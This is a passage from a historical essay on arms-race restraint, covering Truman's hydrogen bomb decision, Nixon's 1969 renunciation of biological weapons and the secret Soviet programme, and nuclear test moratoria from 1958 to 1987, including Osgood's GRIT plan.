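Strauss had the support of Edward Teller, a physicist who had been working on the Super since the war, and of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". According to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the advocates thought the Soviets would eventually succeed, so forgoing the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

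The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that no other country would be stopped from building it if the United States alone decided against it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that it was unwise "to renounce, unilaterally, any weapon" that an enemy could be expected to have.

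The advocates were right about Soviet interest in the bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, began studying it under government orders in June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision. The group was small and the atomic bomb had priority, but the Soviet government had not waited to see what the United States would do. The majority had no good answer to this. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Soviets to follow an American example. Bundy, who sympathised with both men, concluded that neither ever gave a solid reason.

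Their argument about the bomb's value was weaker. In November the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), whose technical points all five commissioners accepted. They advised him that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more atomic bombs. They also warned that an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship, which might make America more vulnerable than Russia. Gordon Dean, the commissioner who sided with Strauss, put more weight on the bomb's psychological effects. He thought that a potential Soviet monopoly might shake Western Europe's confidence, and that Stalin might postpone a war if one American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

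Strauss and the Chiefs both argued against unilateral renunciation. That was a fair reply to Oppenheimer's majority, but it did not address the minority's proposal, because Fermi and Rabi had not asked the United States to go without the bomb while the Soviet Union built one.

### What reached the president

Bundy believed that Truman faced a false choice between renouncing the bomb alone and building it as fast as possible, and that no one presented him with anything else. The second half of this is not quite right. The commissioners' memorandum, with the scientists' report attached, gave him at least five positions:

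| Who | What the United States does first | What it asks of Moscow | If Moscow refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the scientists | Renounces the bomb | Nothing | Still does not build |
| Commissioners Lilienthal and Pike | Announces that it will not build for now | Nothing | Not stated |
| Commissioner Smyth | Makes the same announcement and offers new talks | Talks on controlling atomic energy | Reviews its decision |
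| Fermi and Rabi | Offers to renounce the bomb | The same pledge | Is free to build |
| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Approaches Moscow in secret | Talks on controlling weapons of mass destruction | Builds, if the military agrees |

A conditional offer did reach Truman, and even Strauss was willing to try diplomacy before starting work. But the commissioners gave the Fermi–Rabi plan a single sentence and left out its means of verification. Two pages earlier, in a list of technical points, they had written that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test, but they never connected this to the plan. Bundy was right to complain that nobody worked the idea into a plan that a president could adopt. He found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further.

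Henry Smyth objected to making the offer conditional because he did not want the threat of a Super to hang over negotiations, or American policy to depend on a specific Soviet act. He preferred to decide against the Super first and review the decision later, since a refusal is easier to reverse than a programme already at full speed. This would have made the United States the first to hold back, but not permanently.

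Truman asked Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, to advise him. The three met only twice as a committee. By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the Chiefs' paper "made good sense", and he wanted a quick answer because the press had begun to write about the bomb. On 31 January the three recommended going ahead, in a meeting that took seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice." He announced the decision that day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

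Truman had asked what the Soviets were able to do, and the nods he got in reply did not establish Premise 2, which is about what they would do whatever the United States did. Fermi and Rabi could also have answered yes to his question, since they wanted a Soviet pledge because the Soviets might be able to build the bomb. Bundy still thought that Truman decided correctly on the evidence he had. If the president had renounced the bomb unilaterally and the Soviets had then tested one, the political damage at home would have been enormous.

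### The attempt to postpone the first test

By 1952 the Americans had a promising hydrogen bomb design and planned to test it in November. That spring a panel of consultants on disarmament began meeting at the State Department. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, among the members. Bundy was the panel's executive secretary. Bush saw that a test ban could keep the world free of hydrogen bombs only if it came before the first test. He and Oppenheimer urged Acheson to postpone the November test.

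The panel heard conflicting advice about this, according to minutes that Bundy sent to Dulles (*Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, 1952). A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason for delay, arguing that Moscow would continue towards such weapons in any case. A scientist disagreed, because he thought an American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet programme. He thought the Soviets would not necessarily have gone ahead without it, since the hydrogen bomb was less a means of winning wars than a weapon of horror.

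Later evidence partly supports both men. On 2 December 1952, a month after the American test, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. They were already building it, so the American test did not start their work, though it may have sped it up. Researchers argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that fallout from the test may well have revealed to Soviet scientists the essential secret of the American design, that the fusion fuel burns under strong compression. They found that British scientists later learned the same secret from the debris of a Soviet test.

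The panel also discussed how much cheating an agreement could tolerate. In the first years after the war, people had feared that a dozen hidden atomic bombs might decide a conflict. By 1952, according to Bundy's minutes, no responsible American military leader believed this, so inspectors could miss a few bombs without disaster. Two technical experts told the panel that a few hundred inspectors with the right powers could rule out a major secret programme if a much more thorough inspection came first.

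Acheson judged that the programme had too much technical success and political support to change course, and nobody asked Truman to delay it for the sake of a ban. Secrecy again limited the argument to a small group. According to a note in the Truman Library (1952), Dulles told Acheson in early September that Oppenheimer and another member wanted to discuss whether the panel should report at all, for fear of a leak. The United States still went ahead with the test, exploding the device, known as Mike, on 1 November 1952.

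### How much a delay would have cost

Mike had a yield of about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), but it was far too bulky to use as a weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put its yield at almost half a megaton, twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and note that an aircraft could drop it.

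Strauss took the short gap between the two tests as proof that Truman had acted just in time. He wrote that if the Americans had waited for the Soviet test, they might never have been allowed the time to catch up. This is premise 3, and it depends on treating the two devices as equals. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, classes the 1953 Soviet device as a large boosted atomic bomb and dates the first Soviet test of a design like Mike's to three years after Mike. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov’s turning point*, describes the bomb used in that test, in November 1955, as a 3-megaton design set off at half strength.

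York went further. After comparing the two programmes test by test, he concluded that the United States could have done nothing until August 1953 and still built its own bomb in time, protected in the meantime by a vastly superior atomic stockpile. If he is right, holding back would have been far less dangerous than Strauss feared, even if the Soviets had cheated. His estimate assumes that American scientists would have solved the problem about as quickly after a late start as they actually did. Some of the willingness to wait also came from doubts that the bomb would work. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by early 1951.

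### Whether Stalin would have agreed

Bundy thought that Truman had missed a chance to offer Stalin a ban on thermonuclear tests, much like the ban on atmospheric tests that the powers accepted in 1963. It would have required no inspectors on Soviet soil, where Stalin would not have allowed them, and both countries could have continued theoretical research. Bundy criticized the failure to try, without claiming that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that it would have lasted. He was not a detached historian, having served the panel whose members tried to stop the 1952 test, but his essay is frank about the limits of his case, and the 1949 documents support most of it.

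Sakharov, who became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a famous dissident, rejected the idea that an American halt would have led the Soviets to stop. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have made them give it up. He believed they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity.

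This is valuable testimony from inside the Soviet project, but Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not sit in on Stalin's decisions. He was also writing decades later, after he had come to compare the Soviet state to a cancer cell. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he recalls that his own position in those years was almost a mirror image of Teller's. He may have understood the weapons scientists' attitudes better than Stalin's thinking. Still, Bundy also found no sign of hesitation in Moscow, and the Soviet work had begun before Truman faced a decision. An unconditional American renunciation would very probably not have stopped it.

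His testimony is weaker evidence against a conditional offer. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have gone ahead after a delay of some months. The offer would have revealed little, since the commissioners had told Truman that the general principles of the bomb were no longer secret. A bigger danger was that the Soviets could have dragged out the talks while their physicists kept working, so the offer would have needed a deadline.

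Stalin might also have accepted the ban and cheated. He would have had to test a bomb to be sure it worked, and American instruments would probably have detected the test. But if the 1953 Soviet device was only a boosted atomic bomb, a type that Oppenheimer's committee itself wanted to develop, Moscow could have tested it and denied breaking any promise. A workable ban would have needed a precise line between boosted atomic bombs and hydrogen bombs, and Fermi and Rabi had not drawn one.

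Sakharov may well have been right that no offer would have worked, and Bundy right that making one would have done little harm. If both were right, Truman would still have built the bomb, a few months later than he did, but he would have known Stalin's answer rather than guessing it.

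## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He did not ask Moscow for any commitment. The Soviet Union then signed a treaty banning the weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme known. We therefore know how the Soviet Union responded when the United States stopped first, whereas Truman never learned what Stalin would have done if the United States had held back from the hydrogen bomb. If the racing argument is right, we should expect both this kind of cheating and harm to the side that stopped, but evidence of that harm is much harder to find.

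### What the United States gave up

The American programme began during the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had weapons ready for use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists two lethal bacteria in the stockpile, anthrax and tularemia, along with three germs meant to incapacitate and two toxins. The Army had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. It also had fungi for destroying wheat and rice. In 1968 it tested some of these weapons over the Pacific on animals caged on the decks of ships. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who advised the government on biological weapons, says in PBS's *Plague War* that the published accounts judged the tests very successful and that a modest number of weapons could infect a large area.

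The program Nixon cancelled had not failed, and the generals wanted to keep the weapons. They used a version of the racing argument, that the United States had to match what the Soviet Union could do, but Nixon rejected it (Time, *Banning the Germs*).

### The 1969 review

According to Meselson, nobody had examined the programme carefully for more than fifteen years. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969, and by October the president's National Security Council staff had summarised the findings. The review found that lethal germs were weapons for killing whole populations, and that nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant in an all-out war. Their effects were hard to predict or confine. Answering a germ attack with germs would also be slow, because the United States would have to notice that people were falling ill, send its own weapons and wait for the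 enemy to fall ill. Incapacitating germs seemed useful only for striking first at an unprepared country that could not hit back.

The staff knew little about Soviet work and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". They thought American germ weapons would be of little use even if Moscow did not follow an American renunciation, and they did not predict that it would. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

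Meselson was more worried about imitation. In 1963 he toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, and saw a seven-storey building with fake windows. His guide, a colonel, told him the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought a rich country with nuclear weapons should want weapons of mass killing to stay expensive. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asks in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966) reports that by then he was arguing in public that American policy could only stimulate other countries to develop such weapons.

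Meselson made the military case against biological weapons to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he called a germ attack on a nuclear power "absolutely lunatic", because victims would take days to fall ill and survivors could still fire their country's undamaged missiles. Poor countries without nuclear weapons had more to gain from germ weapons. Meselson also wrote papers for his old Harvard friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In a later summary of the reasoning, included in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990), he argued that the United States could already kill large populations with nuclear weapons. Germs could give the same power to states and terrorists that would never manage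 to build a nuclear bomb, and the American programme was developing a technology they could easily copy.

Meselson has not been consistent about how well the weapons worked. He told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work, but in the PBS interview he called it a myth that American experts had thought germ weapons ineffective. He added that it was a good myth, because people who believe it are less likely to make such weapons. In a letter, Meselson (2006) distinguished a weapon's power to cause casualties from its usefulness to a state. The Pacific tests suggest that the weapons could cause casualties, but to justify stopping, it was enough that a country with nuclear weapons had no good use for them.

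Nixon also had political reasons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes growing public criticism during the Vietnam War and a president eager to look like a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, and Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section of his paper on the subject that had mattered was the one about the president's authority and credibility. These motives fit the military reasoning, since a president can more easily give up a weapon for good publicity when most of his officials see little value in it.

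The order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited the programme to defensive research. It still allowed research into offensive methods when defence required it, and it directed the CIA to keep monitoring other countries.

### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering chemical weapons too. The U.S. Department of State's narrative of the negotiations describes what followed. Canada, Sweden and Britain responded to Nixon's announcement by declaring that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, but none of them was a rival of the United States. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on 30 March 1971. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts that August,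 and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. By then the United States had already destroyed its stocks, in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

The convention had no inspectors because the Soviet Union would support it only without provisions for verification, and the United States and Britain accepted this to get its signature. Inspection would have been hard in any case. The treaty bans germs only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and a vaccine factory may need the same bacteria and tanks as a weapons factory. An inspector would therefore have to judge what the owner meant to do with them. Checking commitments about AI raises a similar problem. The treaty also left states free to build factories that could make biological weapons. A government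 that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

As the Cato Institute notes, the United States acknowledged at the time that nobody could verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It had little reason to refuse the treaty, though, since it had already given up the weapons and even an unreliable Soviet promise was better than none. France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the text, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

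Nixon's decision may have weakened the American position in negotiations over inspections, because the United States could no longer offer to disarm in exchange for them. But nothing in the Soviet position of 1971 suggests that Moscow would ever have accepted inspectors in return for the American stockpile.

### The hidden Soviet programme

Zilinskas finds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the Soviet government decided to set up a large new programme at about the time the Americans were ending theirs. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to try to create germs that would make better weapons than natural ones. The military had its own sites, but much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation of laboratories and factories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing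 Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), the programme's capabilities were far greater than those of any other known biological weapons programme.

The secret nearly came out in 1979, when workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over a ceramics factory and a town nearby. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article suggested as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Because natural anthrax almost always infects people through the skin, an outbreak of inhaled anthrax would have pointed to the laboratory, so Soviet officials blamed contaminated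 meat.

American officials suspected a breach of the convention but could not send anyone to inspect. Even experts remained unsure for years. In May 1990 Meselson told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had continued after the Soviet Union signed the convention. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* says, however, that Russia never properly declared the programme over and that Vladimir Putin resumed denying it had existed.

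Nobody outside knows for certain why Moscow did it. Russia formally declared in 1992 that Soviet leaders had known in 1969 they were far behind, and that they had built standby plants that could produce weapons on Moscow's order. In the PBS interview, Meselson offers three guesses. Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans had perfected the weapon and then stopped to freeze the Soviet Union in second place. They may have believed Nixon and wanted a hedge anyway. Or a small part of the government may have run the programme with little supervision, as had happened in America for fifteen years.

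Some American conduct gave the Soviets grounds for suspicion. Wampler notes that the CIA kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order. But a Senate investigation exposed the stock only in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the discovery cannot have caused the expansion. The permission to study offensive methods for defensive purposes may have mattered more, since outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that research from weapons work.

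### What American restraint cost

The Soviet Union deceived the United States, but that does not show that the United States was worse off for having stopped. To measure the harm from the deception, we compare what happened with a treaty that both sides kept. To measure the cost of restraint, we compare it with a race in which both sides kept building. Invented payoffs, with Washington's first, make the difference clearer:

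| Biological weapons | Moscow holds back | Moscow races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Washington races** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Washington's payoffs are based on the reasoning of 1969. Its own programme adds nothing to its nuclear deterrent and shows other countries how to make a cheap weapon, so racing is worse for Washington whatever Moscow does. Moscow's payoffs are based on the assumption that it wanted the weapons in any case. Soviet cheating lowers Washington's payoff from 4 to 3, but building weapons in response would lower it further, to 1, so Washington would prefer to hold back even if it did not trust Moscow at all.

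Meselson thinks that restraint also did some good, because many more countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued its own. His claim is plausible but hard to test, and he admits that some countries went ahead anyway. The argument that the United States lost little by stopping does not depend on this claim. American biological weapons could not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and a Soviet leader who ordered a biological attack would have faced nuclear retaliation whether or not the United States kept a stockpile at Pine Bluff.

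Critics can reply that this restraint was safe only because the United States kept a huge nuclear arsenal. Without it, Washington's payoff for holding back alone might fall from 3 to below 1, and it would have to race. Meselson conceded something close to this in 1969, when he told Senator Clifford Case that a country without nuclear weapons might use biological ones to deter an attack. The example therefore supports giving up a weapon when another already protects against the threat, which is a much narrower policy than general disarmament.

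Deterrence also has a gap, since a country cannot retaliate against an unknown attacker. When Senator Stuart Symington pressed Meselson on this, Meselson could answer only that an attacker would have to gamble on staying unidentified. The National Security Council staff accepted that a secret attack could kill a large part of the population and that little besides public health measures and better warning devices would help. But keeping biological weapons would not have closed the gap, because they too would have been useless for retaliating against an unknown attacker.

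The United States may also have been lucky. The reviewers had based their judgement on natural germs, which were slow and unreliable, and Soviet scientists were trying to engineer better ones. If they had produced a fast and dependable weapon, the Americans would have had no offensive programme of their own and would have known little about the threat. Meselson and two co-authors argued in a paper submitted to the 1990 hearing that nobody had even proposed a realistic new germ with fundamentally different military properties, though they wrote before the Soviet work became public. Even a much better germ could not have destroyed missiles in silos or submarines. An accidental release, such as the one at Sverdlovsk, was a more serious danger, and so was the chance that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills after the Soviet Union collapsed. These dangers came from the Soviet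 programme, and they count against Nixon's decision only if continuing the American programme would have prevented them. That seems unlikely, because the Soviet military had set up its anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk while the Americans were still building weapons.

### Two true premises and two false ones

Premise 2 of the racing argument, that the rival will build the weapon whatever we do, was true, at least in the sense that American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme. Premise 4 was also true. The convention provided no way to check compliance, and the Soviet deception lasted about twenty years.

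Premise 3, that a state cannot catch up once it falls behind, was false. The Soviet Union was well behind in 1969, and Meselson thinks it probably caught up in research and development. Premise 1 was false for a country with nuclear weapons, because biological weapons gave it no large military advantage. Soviet cheating therefore did not prove the Joint Chiefs right about keeping the stockpile.

Nixon's officials reached a different conclusion about chemical weapons in the same review. Nerve gas works within seconds or minutes, and American retaliation with it would force Soviet troops to fight in the same masks and heavy suits as their opponents. The staff also had better evidence of Soviet chemical weapons than of biological ones, and generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe. The order that unconditionally renounced biological weapons therefore kept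 lethal chemical ones for deterrence and retaliation. In the treaty talks, the United States argued that many countries would be reluctant to give up their chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

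## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958–1987

A government that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps the ones it has and gives up only the chance to try out new designs. If it resumes testing, its rival can usually detect the explosion. The superpowers tried this kind of restraint three times. The Soviet Union broke the first moratorium in 1961, an American pledge in 1963 led to a treaty within eight weeks, and the United States refused to join a Soviet halt that began in 1985.

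### The moratorium of 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from one American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protest spread around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. Eisenhower replied in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished a test series of unprecedented intensity. The Soviet Union had also reserved the right to resume testing if the United States carried out its announced tests.

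Eisenhower had his own reason to want a halt, because a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just told him that the United States could expect to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958, so a ban would preserve an American lead. That summer, experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October if the other two nuclear powers did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, issued a week after the talks opened, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviets were still testing.

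The moratorium that followed was a loose form of conditional restraint, with no treaty and no inspectors. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume testing after the end of the month, though it chose not to for the time being. By the summer of 1961 President Kennedy was preparing to resume. A scientific panel told him there was no urgency, because the United States would keep some technological superiority without tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and in early August Kennedy told his advisers that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He worried mainly about the reaction at the United Nations.

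Khrushchev was the first to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion. The Soviets set off more than 40 devices in two months, including one of at least 50 megatons, the largest bomb ever exploded.

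*Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy's broadcast the following March, describes the damage in some detail. Fourteen of the Soviet tests were of a megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30, while the United States had conducted only 20 before the moratorium. Kennedy conceded that the series had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but he feared that another one might if the West made no further progress. American and British experts thought the Soviets could gain an overall advantage in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. The United States had resumed atmospheric testing by 25 April 1962, less than eight months after the Soviets broke the moratorium. That July the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, still thought that a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead. Premise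 3 of the racing argument, that a state cannot catch up once it falls behind, therefore did not apply.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium, which had left it behind the United States. It gained test data and better warheads but damaged its reputation. Murrow, in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, told Kennedy that press reaction around the world was critical of Moscow. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American programme. He counted 70 Soviet tests and more than a hundred American ones (the true American figure was closer to 200). Usatchev was defending his government, but American experts also thought that the United States was ahead.

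Kennedy's lesson, that the United States should never again offer an "uninspected moratorium", does not quite fit what happened. The Soviets prepared in secret but broke the moratorium in public, and American sensors detected the first blast almost at once. *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (Kennedy, 1962) explained that the inspectors Washington wanted would have checked whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. They would not have found preparations for atmospheric tests. Being ready to resume testing quickly would have helped more. Kennedy said this was impossible because good scientists will not spend years preparing for an experiment that may never happen. Yet after 1963 the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff on standby for atmospheric tests for three decades, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

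### Osgood's plan for taking the first step

While the Soviet series was still going on, the psychologist Charles Osgood was telling students at Harvard that the arms race itself offered some hope, as The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports. If each side's build-up provokes the other's, he reasoned, reductions might do the same in reverse. His book of 1962 called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. The first six rules below paraphrase those that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from the book:

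1. Start with a step that carries little risk, and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps, using science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons.
3. Do not let the rival predict the kind, place or time of a step before the announcement.
4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon see through a trick.
5. Announce each step in public before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
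6. Keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or causes trouble elsewhere.
7. Never endanger the ability to retaliate after an attack.

According to Bidgood in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, a version of the rules that Osgood published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protection against a rival that takes advantage. None of the steps depends on a prior agreement. The sociologist Horowitz even said in *Unilateral Initiatives* that a step is genuine only if it comes with no demand for a matching one.

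An example shows why the first rule matters. Suppose that, compared with racing, stopping completely would leave us 5 points worse off if the rival raced and 1 point better off if it also stopped. If p is the chance that the rival will respond in kind, stopping all at once makes sense only if p is above 5/6. Now suppose we divide the halt into ten equal steps and give up if the rival ignores the first. We risk only 0.5 but could still gain 1, because a rival that answers the first step may go on to answer the other nine. The first step is worth taking if p × 1 is more than (1 − p) × 0.5, or p > 1/3.

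This calculation assumes that a rival that reciprocates a small step will also reciprocate a large one. Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the plan ensures this and that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise. A patient aggressor could reciprocate nine small concessions and exploit the tenth. Keeping the steps equal limits the damage, but under Osgood's rule they become riskier as trust grows.

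Plous tested the central idea in a laboratory experiment published in 1987. Subjects in a perceptual dilemma cooperated more in response to a series of disarmament initiatives than subjects in a prisoner's dilemma did. This suggests that first steps work better on a rival that is mistaken about us than on one that wants to exploit us.

Laboratory subjects, unlike political leaders, do not have to satisfy generals, allies or voters. Horowitz thought that advocates of holding back first overlooked such groups, including arms workers whose jobs depended on the Cold War, and overestimated how rationally officials would act under stress.

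### The pledge and the treaty of 1963

Since 1958 the United States and Britain had been negotiating with the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests, but the talks kept stalling over underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from small earthquakes. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit a sample of suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union, and the two sides disagreed over how many visits to allow each year.

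| | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | As few as 12 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |

Burr and Montford doubt that closing the small gap between five and three inspections would have been enough. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear had some basis, since American officials hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society. A weaker state may refuse inspection to hide either a weapon or the lack of one, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

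Part of the American demand also rested on Air Force analysts' large overestimate of the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Using their figures, Eisenhower's science adviser told him in 1959 that inspectors would have to check every one of some 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching small tests. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the numbers, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheat could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a cavity, which for a 10-kiloton bomb would have needed a volume of about a million cubic metres.

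Tests in the air, under water and in space raised none of these difficulties, because each country could detect them from outside the other's territory, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed for the hydrogen bomb. McNamara noted that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate, insisted on continued underground testing as a condition of their support. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree how to check them and because powerful people wanted to continue them.

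In *American University Commencement*, delivered on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume." Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he accepted the limited ban that he had rejected the previous August, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. The two governments agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow ten days after the speech, though Kennedy had already mentioned that proposal in it.

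It is hard to say how much of this the pledge achieved. Kennedy gave up very little by making it, because the two sides had tested more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962, and a less peaceful president could have made it just as easily. In the same speech he announced the Moscow talks, which the leaders had already arranged in private letters. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing.

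It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood says Kennedy used GRIT and notes that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists Osgood's book in two boxes. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of the plan until many years later and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. By autumn the thaw had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed West German objections, the approaching election and a fear in Washington of losing control, since the Soviets had begun making offers of their own that required a response.

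### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–1987

The third attempt concerned underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all testing from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until at least the new year, and invited the United States to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). He extended the halt four times. In January 1986 he prolonged it to the end of March, and in March he promised to maintain it until the next American test. That test came on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency declared the moratorium over. But after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, Gorbachev extended it to August, and then to 1 January 1987. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* reports that the United States conducted 15 tests between the start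 of the moratorium and August 1986.

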